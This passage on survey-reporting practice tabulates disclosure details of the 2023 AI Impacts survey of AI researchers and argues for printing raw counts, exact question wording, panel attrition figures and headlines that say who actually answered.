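| What to disclose | The 2023 AI Impacts survey |
|---|---|
| Whom the results describe | Authors who published at six AI venues in 2022 |
| Names on the list and invitations delivered | About 21,800 and 18,459 |
| People who answered anything, and this question | 2,778 and 2,704 |
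| What people knew before agreeing | The topic ("the future of AI progress"), some researchers' names and affiliations, and links to past surveys |
| Payment and reminders | $50 and at least four reminders |
| Ways to decline the question | None, except leaving the survey |
| Result among respondents | 38% gave at least a 10% chance |
| Range with no assumptions | 6–91% |
| Selection ratio that would push the result below a quarter | 1.8 |

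Raw counts are useful even when a report also gives percentages, because readers can use them to check the percentages. O'Brien and colleagues state a response rate of 10.6%, but they invited 515 people and heard from 53, which is 10.3%, a trivial difference.

A report should also print the exact wording of each question, to prevent mistakes like the one the Forecasting Research Institute made with its 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress.

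Forecasting platforms and panels should also report how many members were eligible to answer, how many did, how old the typical forecast is and how many people have left since the first round. If they report a change over time, they should give a separate figure for the change among people who answered both times.

Headlines should specify who answered the survey. The survey supports the statement "Of the 15% of invited researchers who replied, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome", but not the neater "38% of AI researchers".
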